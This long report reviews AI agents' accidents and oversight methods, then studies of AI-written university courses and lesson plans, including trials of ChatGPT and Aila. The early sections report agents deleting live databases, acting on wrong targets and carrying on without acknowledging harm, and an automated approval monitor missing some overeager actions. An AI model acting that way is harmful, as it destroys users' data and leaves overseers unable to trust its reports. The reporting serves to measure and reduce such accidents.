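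Agents keep far more autonomy if they need human approval only for irreversible steps rather than for every step. Darwin AI, a company blog, cites research by Anthropic in which 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, or about four in a job with 500 actions. But irreversible actions can be hard to recognize. At Railway, a deletion could be undone if it was made on the website, but not if a program requested it. Approval also does little good if the person doesn't look closely. In a survey of 1,100 developers that TechTarget cites, only 48% said they always check AI-written code before committing it.

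Another option is to let software approve the agent's actions, as Anthropic's Auto Mode does. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's own tests found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of the overeager actions it should have stopped. If it missed 17% of the accidents in the example above, they would happen every 59 days instead of every ten. With 1,000 tasks a day and 100 actions per task, it would also block about 400 harmless actions a day. That may be a good tradeoff for ordinary programming, but Anthropic warns that Auto Mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

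### Nobody has published an accident rate

Several groups collect reports of accidents involving agents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, from November 2026, covers 199 incidents, 67 of them involving coding agents. In 25 of the 199, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong environment or file path. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, but these include demonstrations by researchers as well as cases in which someone was harmed. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* covers 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The totals can't be added because the same accident may appear in more than one collection.

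Collections of incident reports are useful for learning how accidents happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% remained unaware. The 8% figure must be too low for accidents in general, since someone has to notice an accident to report it.

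These collections can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen, because most accidents probably never become public and nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely over the same period. Sixty-seven incidents in 10 million tasks would mean an accident rate 1,000 times higher than the same number in 10 billion.

There is also no comparable accident rate for human engineers, who delete live databases too. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. A fair comparison would count accidents per task for people and agents doing similar work with the same permissions. Agents could have fewer accidents per task and still cause more accidents overall because they complete more tasks. If engineers had one accident per 10,000 tasks and completed 50 tasks a day, they would have one about every 200 days.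 Agents with half that accident rate that completed 1,000 tasks a day would have one about every 20 days.

Companies could supply part of the missing data from their own records. OpenAI already classifies its agents' tasks as successes or failures, so it could also report how many ended with someone restoring a system from a backup.

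## Teams of agents that write whole university courses

A mistake in a lecture can go unnoticed for much longer than a deleted database, and students may not discover it until the exam, if at all. Several systems that write university courses try to catch such mistakes by having a language model play different members of a university's staff, with one drafting the materials and another reviewing them.

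The main example is Instructional Agents, which Yao and colleagues at Arizona State University presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Given as little as a course title, it writes learning objectives, a syllabus, slides, a lecturer's script and assessments.

### Five staff roles and a simulated student

All the roles run on the same model with different instructions. They work through the first three stages of ADDIE in order.

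| Stage | Roles | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Teaching faculty, instructional designer, course coordinator | Objectives, a profile of the students, a list of available resources |
| Design | Teaching faculty, instructional designer | Weekly syllabus, plans for the slides and assessments |
| Development | Teaching faculty, instructional designer, teaching assistant | Slides, scripts, quizzes, project instructions |
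| Review at the end of development | Program chair, simulated student | Comments for a final revision |

Each step passes its text to the next. To make slides, the designer role writes an outline, and the faculty role fills in each slide using the neighboring slides as context. The teaching assistant role then converts the result into LaTeX, a typesetting language, and an ordinary program compiles it into a PDF. The instructions also call for three to five multiple-choice questions per slide, with explanations of the answers, which means 90 to 150 questions to check at the default length of 30 slides.

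In Anthropic's terms, this is closer to a workflow than to a team of agents, because programmers fixed the order of the steps. By default, each step also includes only one round of discussion among the roles.

### One learning objective on its way to a quiz

In an invented example, the faculty and designer roles agree during analysis on an objective for a data mining course: students should be able to choose a suitable measure for judging a fraud detector and justify the choice.

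The slide for it describes 10,000 card payments, 50 of them fraudulent. A program that never reports fraud classifies 99.5% of the payments correctly. The slide therefore introduces recall, the share of fraudulent payments that a program catches, which is zero here.

The teaching assistant role then writes the question "Which formula gives the recall of a classifier?" The question is clear and fits the slide, but a student can answer it from memory without being able to choose a measure. A better question would compare that program with a second one that is right about only 97% of payments but catches 45 of the 50 frauds. It would tell students that the bank has time to check 400 payments by hand, then ask which program the bank should use and why.

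The designer role should catch the weak question, because it is instructed to match every question to an objective and to a level of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering facts upward. Recalling a formula belongs at the bottom, well below justifying a choice. If the designer role misses the question, the program chair role could still catch it when reviewing whether the assessments are valid. The simulated student probably won't, since it comments mainly on whether the materials are clear and useful, and this question is clear.

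The fault is harder to catch if it starts in the slide. Suppose the slide only lists formulas. The system writes its questions slide by slide, so a question about formulas will match the slide. A reviewer has to go back to the objective to see that both are wrong. The reviewing roles also run on the model that wrote the slide, so they may miss the same errors.

Compiling the slides is the only check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, and it detects only errors in their code. With GPT-4o mini, the model used for most of the results, slides compiled 91.8% of the time. The failures mostly came from small errors such as a stray "&" and were easy to fix.

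### Four levels of human involvement

In autonomous mode, a person supplies only the course name or topic. The agent acting as course coordinator is supposed to provide data on enrollment and past student feedback, but here it has none, so it must invent a plausible class of students.

Catalog-guided mode fixes this by starting from a form that describes the students, the instructor's preferences, the course structure and the university's rules. In a sample form, the students know Python but some have gaps in their mathematics. In feedback-guided mode, an instructor reads what the roles have produced and asks for changes, and the system runs that step again. This mode has no form. Full co-pilot mode uses the form and pauses after every step for approval or corrections.

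The system mostly responds to feedback by regenerating the material rather than editing the relevant passage, so an instructor who objects to one paragraph may have to reread the others.

### What instructors thought of the materials

Yao and colleagues tested all four modes on five courses: data mining, machine learning, large-scale data processing, introductory AI and reinforcement learning. For each course they recruited five raters, a mix of faculty and senior doctoral students with teaching experience. The raters used a rubric adapted from Quality Matters, a widely used standard for online courses, with criteria such as whether the assessments match the objectives.

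The scale measures how much work the material still needs. A score of 5 means it is ready to use, 4 means it needs minor revisions, 3 means its structure or clarity needs moderate revision, and 1 means someone has to start again. The table shows scores averaged over the five courses.

| | Autonomous | Catalog-guided | Feedback-guided | Full co-pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning objectives | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
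| Syllabus | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Assessments | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Slides | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Scripts | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Whole package | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **3.5** | **3.5** | **3.7** |
| Instructor's time | None | 10–15 minutes | 20–30 minutes | 30–45 minutes |
| Running time | 2.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Computing cost | $0.22 | $0.31 | $0.29 | $0.36 |

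Even the best mode falls a little short of "minor revisions". The catalog makes the best use of an instructor's time, since 10 to 15 minutes of work yields about 70% of the improvement from full co-pilot mode. This is plausible because a course title leaves out almost everything about the students and the university, which a model can't work out on its own.

The times in the table cover the work of running the system but not the revision that the scores describe, which nobody timed. Yao and colleagues conclude that the system significantly reduces preparation time, but they base this on the raters' estimates of how much editing remained and on comments from a few reviewers. An instructor who spends 40 minutes in co-pilot mode and then two days fixing the slides may have saved very little time.

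### How precise the ratings are

The panels were small, and perhaps smaller than planned. For three of the five courses, the published averages could come from complete ratings by four people but not by five.

A test of the separate roles suggests that the ratings are also noisy. The average was 2.33 when a single role did everything and 3.01 for the full team in autonomous mode, and Yao and colleagues conclude that dividing the work is necessary. But when they removed only the teaching assistant role, the slides and scripts got worse while the rating for the whole package rose from 2.78 to 3.86, higher than it scored with an instructor's help at every step. It's hard to see why the package would improve so much when parts of it got worse, so chance probably explains much of the change. Differences of half a point between modes deserve some caution too.

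Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, averaged 2.94, almost the same as the full team in autonomous mode. It scored slightly higher than the team on four of the six outputs. Yao and colleagues list Copilot among the alternative models, so it may have run inside the same pipeline. If it worked alone, the team's main advantage over it was better slides.

The raters did not score any courses prepared by people, so a score of 3.7 can't show whether the system's materials are worse than what universities already use. Instructors might well want moderate changes to a colleague's course too, just as METR's maintainers rejected some of the human patches.

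All five courses are also in computing, where lecture notes and textbooks are plentiful online and models do well. A seminar that depends on discussing a novel, or a chemistry course built around a particular laboratory, could be much harder to write.

### Models as judges of teaching materials

People gave all the scores above. Yao and colleagues also had three OpenAI models apply the same rubric, but almost all the models' scores fell between 2.9 and 3.1, while the human scores varied much more. Scores this close together are little help in choosing between courses, even if their average is about right.

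Other model judges give scores that are too high. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 12 school science units on nine criteria, each from 0 to 3. Two experts reviewed the scores and agreed with 87.1% of Gemini's, 84.3% of GPT-4o's and 37.0% of Claude's, or 69.6% overall.

This doesn't show that Gemini is a good judge, because the researchers had deliberately chosen high-quality units and Gemini's average score was 2.96 out of 3. A program that gave every unit full marks without reading it would probably have done about as well. Claude's average was 2.18, which was apparently too strict for these units. Researchers would have to include poor units to find out whether either model can recognize them.

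In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025), a model judge was less discerning than expert teachers and gave all the competing systems nearly full marks on several criteria. The paper also warns that model judges tend to prefer longer texts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a broader critique, points out that model judges' explanations sound convincing even when wrong, and that small changes to a text can reverse a judge's verdict.

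A model acting as judge may also favor text that resembles its own. The Arizona data can't show whether this happens, because the writers and judges in the main comparison were all OpenAI models, and a preference for the company's style would have helped every writer equally. The risk matters most when a model's score is the only evidence of a system's quality.

### EduPlanner's loop of evaluator and optimizer

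EduPlanner depends on model scores both to improve its work and to measure the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EduPlanner*, built it to write mathematics lesson plans, and tested it on algebra. It begins with a "Skill-Tree", which rates a class on five abilities, such as calculation and logical reasoning. An evaluator, a Llama model trained on 100 plans that experts had marked, predicts how such students would do on a set of test questions after the lesson:

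R = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T) / T

Here fᵢ is the predicted result on question i, T is the number of questions, and R is the plan's score. The evaluator also lists the plan's strengths and weaknesses. An optimizer running on GPT-4 uses these lists to write new versions of the plan, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. A third role, the analyst, adds common student mistakes to the worked examples.

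The loop addresses a weakness of Instructional Agents, which does not measure whether a revision improved anything. The final comparison used a different score, based on clarity, completeness, depth, practicality and fit to the students. EduPlanner scored 88 out of 100, and GPT-4 on its own scored 49. With only the evaluator and optimizer, EduPlanner scored 74. Adding the Skill-Tree raised its score to 84, and adding the analyst raised it to 88.

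The comparison with GPT-4 was unfair. Zhang and colleagues limited GPT-4's plan to 200 words, although the criteria included completeness and depth. EduPlanner's sample plan is clearly longer. GPT-4's instructions also didn't describe the students, which would explain much of its low score for fit (31, against EduPlanner's 83.7). The comparison between versions of EduPlanner is more informative, but a model scored those plans too, and the evaluator that guides EduPlanner's rewriting uses the same five criteria. Repeated rewriting could therefore produce plans that a model scores highly whether or not they help students, and no students used the plans.

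### Feedback from a real audience

*An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes online guides to AI tools and gets its feedback from people. The guides are much smaller than university courses and go out of date within months. Ordinary scripts collect popular topics from YouTube and Reddit. An agent then researches one topic and writes an outline. Once a person approves the outline, the agent writes the guide. It may use videos to learn what people want to know, but it has to confirm every factual claim against official documentation. A person approves the finished guide before it goes online.

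Afterward, software records how people respond to the social media posts advertising each guide and rewrites a file of rules that the agent must follow next time. One rule is that a post's first sentence must address the reader or the tool, never the author. A person can override any rule.

Between March and July 2026 the pipeline published 26 guides. The operator reports spending about an hour and a half a week on three new guides, and a later version cost an average of $1.35 per guide.

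This is the only one of these designs that automates ADDIE's evaluation stage, but it evaluates the posts that advertise its guide, not the guide itself. The engagement score counts each reaction once, each share twice and each comment three times, and readers have to comment with a keyword to receive the guide. The most successful post had 1,711 comments, which supplied about 90% of its score. Such a score can identify a popular topic, but it can't identify a confusing explanation in the guide, because readers comment before they have seen it. The average score fell by a third between the first and second periods of analysis, for reasons that Hernandez and colleagues can't separate. They say that none of their figures measures learning.

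### Slides written as code

Paiva (2026), who teaches engineering in São Paulo, took the comparison with software further in *Curriculum as Code* and used the materials in real classes. Paiva wrote slides as LaTeX code and figures as short Python programs, so the computer could reject anything that didn't run. Instructional Agents also compiles its slides, but Paiva adds explicit rules from the instructor's teaching, such as a limit on bullet points and an activity after each piece of theory.

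The process has six steps:

1. The model condenses the description of the students' project into three paragraphs.
2. It learns the instructor's style from earlier materials.
3. It receives the technical rules for the slides.
4. It drafts a lesson plan, which the instructor corrects.
5. It writes the slides one section at a time.
6. A second model reviews the slides, and then the instructor does.

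Paiva ran these steps by hand through a web page, so Gemini worked as an assistant, not an agent. The reviewing model, DeepSeek, came from another company, which makes shared blind spots less likely than in Instructional Agents, where one model plays every role.

Over a year, Paiva made materials for eight course modules covering 28 student projects. Two colleagues reviewed the first-year materials and found no mathematical errors, and six professors then taught from them. Preparation time fell from an average of eight hours to two. That figure compares Paiva's work alone with earlier years at the same institution, and Paiva designed the process and knows it better than any new user would.

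Students in six of the modules rated the quality and clarity of the materials between 8.5 and 9.9 out of 10, with 604 ratings in all. The highest ratings came from the smallest groups, including 9.9 from 13 students. These ratings are encouraging, but Paiva doesn't compare them with ratings of earlier, handmade slides and reports no exam results.

### A course that students took and sat tests in

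*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest classroom record. It describes how agents helped produce a 13-week course in the theory of computation at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) in spring 2026. The agents could search the textbook, edit files, compile documents and record every change in git. Each week one agent drafted a learning sheet, practice problems and a closed-book test, another criticized the drafts, and the instructor approved them.

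The course replaced lectures with self-study, during which students could ask an AI assistant for explanations. Each class began with a test on the previous week's material, which students took without AI or notes.

Because the files were in git, Liu and colleagues could count the mistakes that somebody later corrected. Of 273 answers in the answer keys, 10 needed corrections to their content, such as a missing condition in a proof. The true number of errors may be higher, since this count excludes any that went unnoticed. In one draft, the reviewer caught a plausible but invalid shortcut in a proof before students saw it.

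Test scores were high, with 201 of 251 results reaching 100 of the 130 available points, enough for full credit. But the same agents had written both the practice problems and the tests, and the team had to start removing questions that were nearly the same in both. Some students may have learned to recognize the questions without understanding the theory. A final exam counted for 70% of the grade, but Liu and colleagues have no results from it and claim no gain in learning.

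They also surveyed 18 students. Ten thought they had learned both faster and more deeply than in a lecture course. Seven said they could rarely or only sometimes tell when an AI explanation was wrong, which makes the reports of better learning harder to trust. There was no comparison class, and the course had changed its teaching, assessment and materials at the same time, so even excellent exam results wouldn't have shown which change was responsible.

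### What other classroom studies measured

Leinonen, Zhang and Hellas (2026), in *AI-Generated Slides*, compared AI-written and human-written slides in one web programming course at Aalto University in Finland. They first had five AI tools turn the instructor's textbook chapters into slides. The two coding agents, Cursor and Claude Code, did best. The instructor cut some material from their slides, corrected the formatting and used them in 10 of 22 lecture segments. Students rated both kinds of slides 5.1 out of 7 on average and couldn't reliably tell which were which, though they tended to guess that slides they disliked came from AI. The study provides little evidence about whether AI can design a course, because the instructor had already chosen and explained the content in the textbook. It also did not measure learning.

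Other systems teach students but leave much of the course design to people. MAIC, a teaching platform from Tsinghua University, gives each student AI teachers and classmates. Li and Zheng report an initial test in two courses with over 500 volunteers. *Student-AI Interaction in an LLM-Empowered Learning Environment* (2025) reports that human teachers and assistants work with agents on the platform's slides and scripts. *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes a graduate course in which students learned each topic mainly by questioning an AI instructor, but the human instructor supplied the slides that set the scope.

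Newer designs combine preparation and teaching. In *LecturaAgents* (Sesay, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents prepares a lecture for one student, and a "professor" agent then delivers it aloud while writing on the slides. Expert educators assessed the materials and the teaching. In *Agentic University* (2026), the student joins the team, and the student's results help determine what the agents prepare next.

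The best evidence that AI-planned lessons can teach comes from tutoring. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors decided what to teach, planned the lessons and taught students preparing for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Each tutor saw the student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. Students gained about as much as those with human tutors (a difference of less than 0.25 standard deviations). The study can't show how much of the gain came from the plan and how much from the conversation, because a tutor can abandon the plan when a student is lost. A semester-long course for 200 people has to work without such constant adjustment.

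A much larger trial shows why student ratings like Paiva's, and measures of engagement, are poor substitutes for exams. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes, so the trial did not test courses written by agents. Students with the tools scored higher on supervised exams, but their course activity and satisfaction did not change.

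A university could test agent-written materials in the same way by assigning them at random to some sections of a large course and giving every section the same supervised exam. Paiva's first-year modules each had six parallel classes, enough to try this on a small scale.

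## The quality of AI-written lesson plans and the time they save

Most schoolteachers who plan with AI ask a chat assistant for part of a lesson, such as a quiz or an idea for an activity, and fit the result into their own plan, rather than using a team of agents. Two large English trials have timed this kind of work against a comparison group. Good evidence on the quality of the plans is scarcer.

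### How much planning teachers do with AI

In a 2025 study of how educators use Claude, Anthropic analyzed about 74,000 conversations from accounts with university email addresses. Of these, 57% were about developing curricula, 13% about academic research and 7% about assessing students. The person and the model worked together in 77.4% of the conversations about teaching tasks, such as writing practice problems, and the person handed over the whole task in the rest. One professor said the model needs guidance on the level of the material and on what the class has already covered.

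The 57% depends on how Anthropic selected the conversations, so it doesn't show that professors use AI mostly for curricula. Anthropic doesn't ask its users what they do for a living, so it searched for tasks that only an educator is likely to have, such as creating a syllabus or grading. The search kept about 1.5% of the conversations from university addresses. A search for syllabi finds a lot of curriculum work, and it probably misses a lecturer who wants a better way to explain a difficult concept.

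Surveys suggest that the share of schoolteachers using AI has stopped growing in the United States. Gallup found that six in ten teachers used AI for their work in the 2024–25 school year (Malek Ash, *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*) and 59% did a year later (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The EdWeek Research Center also found that use had held steady over the past year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). In Britain, use is still rising. YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology show, and Bett Brasil reports that the share using AI every week had doubled in a year, from 26% to 52%. Among users, 76% made lesson plans, worksheets and other materials with it.

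AI plays a smaller part in lesson planning than the share of teachers who use it for planning suggests. *From novelty to normal*, published by the Chartered College of Teaching, describes a 2026 survey in which 54% of the teachers who had used AI for schoolwork said they used it for lesson planning. But only 14% of teachers had used it to plan their most recent lesson, and nearly all of those had used it for just part of the plan.

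### Blind comparisons with professional designers

Sarkar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Feedback to Choice*, asked experienced mathematics educators to choose between lesson plans without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers prepared 400 requests, each with a grade, a title, two or three learning objectives and a standard from the Common Core, which sets out what students in many American states should learn. For each request, they obtained one plan from professional curriculum designers, one from GPT-4 with carefully written instructions, and one from LLaMA-2-13b, a small open model they had trained further on expert-designed plans.

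Every plan had a warm-up, main tasks and a cool-down, which sums up the lesson and checks what students have learned. Between March and July 2024, 16 educators with more than ten years' experience compared 529 pairs of plans. They picked the better version of each part, and then the plan they would be more likely to use.

| Share of choices that went to the professionals | Against GPT-4 | Against LLaMA-2 |
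|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Main tasks | 67.0% | 59.5% |
| Cool-down | 40.3% | 42.1% |
| Plan they would use | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Average of all four | 58.7% | 53.6% |

The educators' choice of which plan to use is more informative than the averages in the last row, which Sarkar and colleagues lead with. The averages give the cool-down as much weight as the main tasks, which take up most of a lesson. When choosing a plan to use, the educators clearly preferred the professionals' plans to GPT-4's. The professionals' lead over LLaMA-2 could be chance, since the 95% interval for how often their plans were chosen across 190 pairs runs from about 49% to 63%. The interval would be somewhat wider if it allowed for the same few educators judging many pairs each.

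The researchers also conclude that AI plans become more competitive in higher grades. This holds for LLaMA-2, which lost to the professionals in elementary school, drew in middle school and won 59.2% of the choices in high school, but not for GPT-4. Educators chose GPT-4's plans 38.5% of the time in elementary school, 54.5% in middle school and, judging by the published totals, about 41% in high school. The middle-school figure comes from only 28 pairs, so GPT-4 may well have been about equally weak at every level.

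In their comments, educators praised the AI plans for their structure, but preferred how the professionals' plans handled group work and class discussion and supported students with disabilities or those still learning English. The models may have done well at summing up lessons because that is mostly a matter of rearranging what is already in the plan. Planning a productive discussion of fractions for a class of 25 ten-year-olds requires some understanding of children that age.

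The comparison was a little unfair to the professionals, because a search program picked the closest match for each request from free online collections, while the models wrote their plans to order. On the other hand, the educators judged the models' plans unedited, and a teacher would normally fix the weak parts before using one. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the size of the professionals' lead is now mainly of historical interest. The method is still good, and anyone could repeat it with a current model.

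### Rubric scores and luck

Rubrics are less good at telling plans apart. In *Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers*, 20 American mathematics and science teachers scored activities written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used four criteria from Quality Matters, worth 11 points in all, which covered whether an activity served its objectives, supported active learning, and spelled out what the teacher and the students had to do.

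The simplest system sent the model one request, "Generate learning activity", along with the subject, grade, standard and objective. Its activities averaged 9.55 out of 11. The best of the more elaborate multi-agent systems averaged 10.05, a difference that chance could explain. Yet the same teachers strongly preferred the elaborate system's activities in their written comments, calling them more creative and closer to ready for the classroom. A one-line request was enough to get 87% of the points, which suggests that the rubric mostly checks whether the expected parts are there. A plan can state its objectives, include a discussion and tell the teacher when to give feedback, and still be dull or wrong for the class.

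The paper also summarizes earlier research that found more serious weaknesses. ChatGPT's mathematics tasks tended to ask students to follow a procedure without having to show that they understood it, and some AI-written curriculum materials were repetitive and shallow. Dornburg and Davin reported in 2024 that AI-written plans for foreign-language lessons varied a great deal from one run to the next.

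This variation is normal because a language model usually chooses each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce a good plan one time and a poor one another. One good plan is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good. A study that judges a single plan per request is partly measuring luck, though the luck averages out over hundreds of requests.

Because the plans vary, teachers can improve their chances of getting a usable one by asking again. If each plan has a 60% chance of being usable, the chance that at least one of three is usable is 94%. But somebody has to read the rejected plans, and asking again won't remove a fault that appears in every plan, such as questions that ask only for procedures.

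### Science teachers with ChatGPT

The first large trial of how much time AI saves teachers took place in England in 2024. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER) ran the trial, which was commissioned by the Hg Foundation and the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that pays for trials in schools. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reported the results that December.

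The trial involved 259 teachers of Year 7 or 8 science (students aged 11 to 13) in 68 schools. NFER randomly chose half of the schools to use ChatGPT, with an online guide, and asked the others to avoid generative AI. Teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary for ten weeks. The main result uses only weeks six to ten, after the ChatGPT group had had a chance to learn the tool.

In those weeks, teachers without AI spent 81.5 minutes a week preparing their Year 7 and 8 science lessons, while those with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes, or 25.3 minutes (31%) less. The teachers using ChatGPT mostly asked it for quiz questions or activity ideas, and rarely for a whole lesson.

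Miller's *History with HAL 9000* describes how five science teachers ranked 30 sets of materials, 15 from each group, to see whether quality had suffered. The teachers did not know which group each set came from. They ranked the sets for clarity, engagement, suitability for the class and scientific accuracy, and found no difference between the groups. In three cases somebody questioned the accuracy of the science, but NFER checked the ChatGPT conversations and found no errors in them.

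This is reassuring but not strong evidence. With 15 sets in each group, a test would detect a drop in quality of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. Teachers also chose which materials to send in, and probably sent the ones they were happiest with, as two of the evaluators, Poet and Aston, acknowledge in *Teachers’ use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time*.

The panel also judged materials that teachers had already checked and adapted. The result therefore applies to teachers working with ChatGPT (the free version, based on GPT-3.5) and doesn't show that ChatGPT's own output was as good as a teacher's. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to let teachers use the tool, but it doesn't support using an agent to write lessons on its own.

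### How Aila uses vetted lessons

ChatGPT has no information about a particular school's curriculum unless the teacher describes it. Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes lessons for English schools, offers a free lesson-planning assistant called Aila that is meant to fix this.

A teacher using Aila picks a year group, a subject and a topic. Aila suggests a learning objective based on the National Curriculum, then activities, and the teacher refines the plan by chatting with Aila or editing it by hand. Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)* explains that the chat runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds similar lessons among Oak's own and the model draws on them as it writes. Teachers can see these lessons.

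Subject specialists wrote the stored lessons, and Oak National Academy has checked their quality. One teacher in Oak's early research trusted Aila for this reason. Oak says Aila draws on these lessons "wherever possible", but for a topic they don't cover well, the plan depends much more on GPT-4o's training.

Vetted sources reduce mistakes but can't rule them out, because teachers usually want something the vetted material doesn't contain. Suppose a vetted lesson adds 1/2 and 1/4, and a teacher asks for a version about football that uses thirds and fifths. The model has to write new questions and work out the answers. The original lesson is a good guide to the order of the steps, but it doesn't include the new answers, such as 1/3 + 2/5 = 11/15, so the model's arithmetic can't be checked against it.

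Oak therefore also evaluates Aila's lessons automatically. In *How do we ensure our AI-generated resources are high-quality?*, Clark (2025) announced a paper on the method, which Oak uses to find ways to make the lessons better and safer. Software can check far more lessons than teachers could read, and Oak can compare scores before and after a change to Aila. But the model judges that gave nearly every school science unit full marks showed that automatic scores have limits, and an independent trial with teachers is a better test.

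### The Aila trial

That trial ran in the autumn term of 2025, and NFER published its report in October 2026. The trial covered 464 teachers of children aged seven to 11 in 108 schools, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers’ lesson planning time by a quarter*. For ten weeks, one randomly chosen group used Aila as much or as little as they liked, in any subject, and the other group had to plan without it.

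| | ChatGPT trial | Aila trial |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 259 | 464 |
| Lessons counted | Science in Years 7 and 8 | All subjects, ages 7 to 11 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | No Aila, but other AI tools allowed |
| Weekly preparation in the comparison group | 81.5 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Weekly preparation with the tool | 56.2 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Saving | 25 minutes (31%) | 49 minutes (24%) |
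| Share of lessons planned with the tool | About a third | About 7% |

The two percentages measure different things. The ChatGPT trial compared AI with no AI, while the Aila trial compared Aila with whatever teachers would otherwise have done, which in 2025 often included using another AI assistant. One would therefore expect a smaller saving in the Aila trial even if Aila were the better tool.

Independent teachers judged the Aila group's materials no worse than the other group's. But if the materials they judged reflected ordinary use, only about one in 14 involved Aila, so the two groups' materials would have looked alike even if Aila's lessons were poor. The ChatGPT trial had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

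The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that 19% of the Aila group never used it and that use declined over the ten weeks. Many teachers preferred other AI tools, and fewer than one in five thought that Aila had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. Aila plans lessons from scratch, which the EEF suggests teachers don't often need to do because they already have lessons from previous years that only need adapting. Miller describes a similar situation in the ChatGPT trial, where most of the schools that NFER studied closely had ready-made slides for every lesson.

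### How a tool for one lesson in 14 could save a quarter of the time

It is hard to see how Aila saved teachers 49 minutes a week when they used it for only 7% of their lessons. If every lesson took the same time to prepare, those lessons would take about 14 minutes a week, so even eliminating all of that preparation would save far less than 49 minutes. The ChatGPT trial has a milder version of the same problem. Teachers used ChatGPT for a third of their lessons, and a third of 81.5 minutes is about 27 minutes, so a saving of 25 minutes would mean that ChatGPT eliminated nearly all the preparation for those lessons.

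The most natural explanation is that some lessons take much longer to prepare than others. A lesson reused from last year may take a few minutes, and a new one an hour. Suppose a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week and uses Aila for just under two of them (7%). If those lessons would have taken an hour each to prepare, Aila would have had to save 28 minutes on each, which is believable. Every other lesson would then take only about four minutes to prepare, which is low but not absurd in a school with a full set of slides.

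The diaries may also be part of the answer, because teachers knew which group they were in, and those asked to try a time-saving tool may have rounded their hours down. The trials depend on both groups reporting their hours in the same way, though not on teachers guessing how much time AI saved them, which the developers in METR's study misjudged badly.

The EEF gives both results its "high" security rating, for the design and conduct of the trials. It also notes that teachers who used Aila more saved more time. This is consistent with a real effect, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the amount of use was not randomly assigned, and keen users may be quicker at everything on a computer. Together, the trials make it very likely that assistants save some preparation time, but the exact figure of 49 minutes is less certain than the rating suggests.

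### Why surveys promise so much more

Even at face value, the time saved in the trial is far below the figures usually reported in headlines. When Aila launched, Oak said that qualitative research with around 60 teachers had found a saving of about three and a half hours a week (Booth, in *Meet Aila, Oak Academy’s new AI assistant*). Teachers in the trial who didn't use Aila spent less time than that on all their preparation. Gallup's 2025 survey put the saving for weekly AI users at 5.9 hours a week, the basis for its claim that they save six weeks a year. The trial's saving of 49 minutes a week comes to about 32 hours over a 39-week school year, which is less than one working week.

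These figures don't strictly contradict each other. Gallup asked about all of a teacher's work, including marking and administration, and its figure covers only teachers who chose to use AI every week. The trial average includes teachers who never opened Aila. If the whole saving came from the 81% who did, they saved about an hour each, which still leaves a gap of almost five hours. Gallup's figure also relies on enthusiasts estimating how long their work would have taken without AI. The trials are the better guide for a school deciding how many lessons to add to a teacher's timetable.

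### Where the saved minutes go

The time AI saves teachers often doesn't shorten their working hours. In the YouGov survey, half of the teachers said that AI had cut their workload, but only a third said it had cut their hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload (Kenney, 2026, *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*). TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* reports that more than half were working the same hours as before. The science teachers in the ChatGPT trial typically spent the saved time on other planning or teaching tasks, though some reduced their overall workload.

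Saving time on some tasks doesn't necessarily shorten a teacher's working week, but it can still be valuable. In Gallup's latest survey, 64% of the teachers who used AI said it had freed up time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. A teacher who spends half an hour less on worksheets and half an hour more with a struggling student works the same number of hours but makes better use of them.

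Teachers may also spend some of the saved time checking the AI's work. The trials should already include most of this, since a teacher who corrects a quiz before class would record that time in the diary as lesson preparation. But the trials can't distinguish quick checking from skipped checking. If a teacher spends two minutes on a quiz that needs ten, the diary shows eight more minutes saved, and any errors the teacher missed may be found only later, such as when a student asks why the answer key is wrong.

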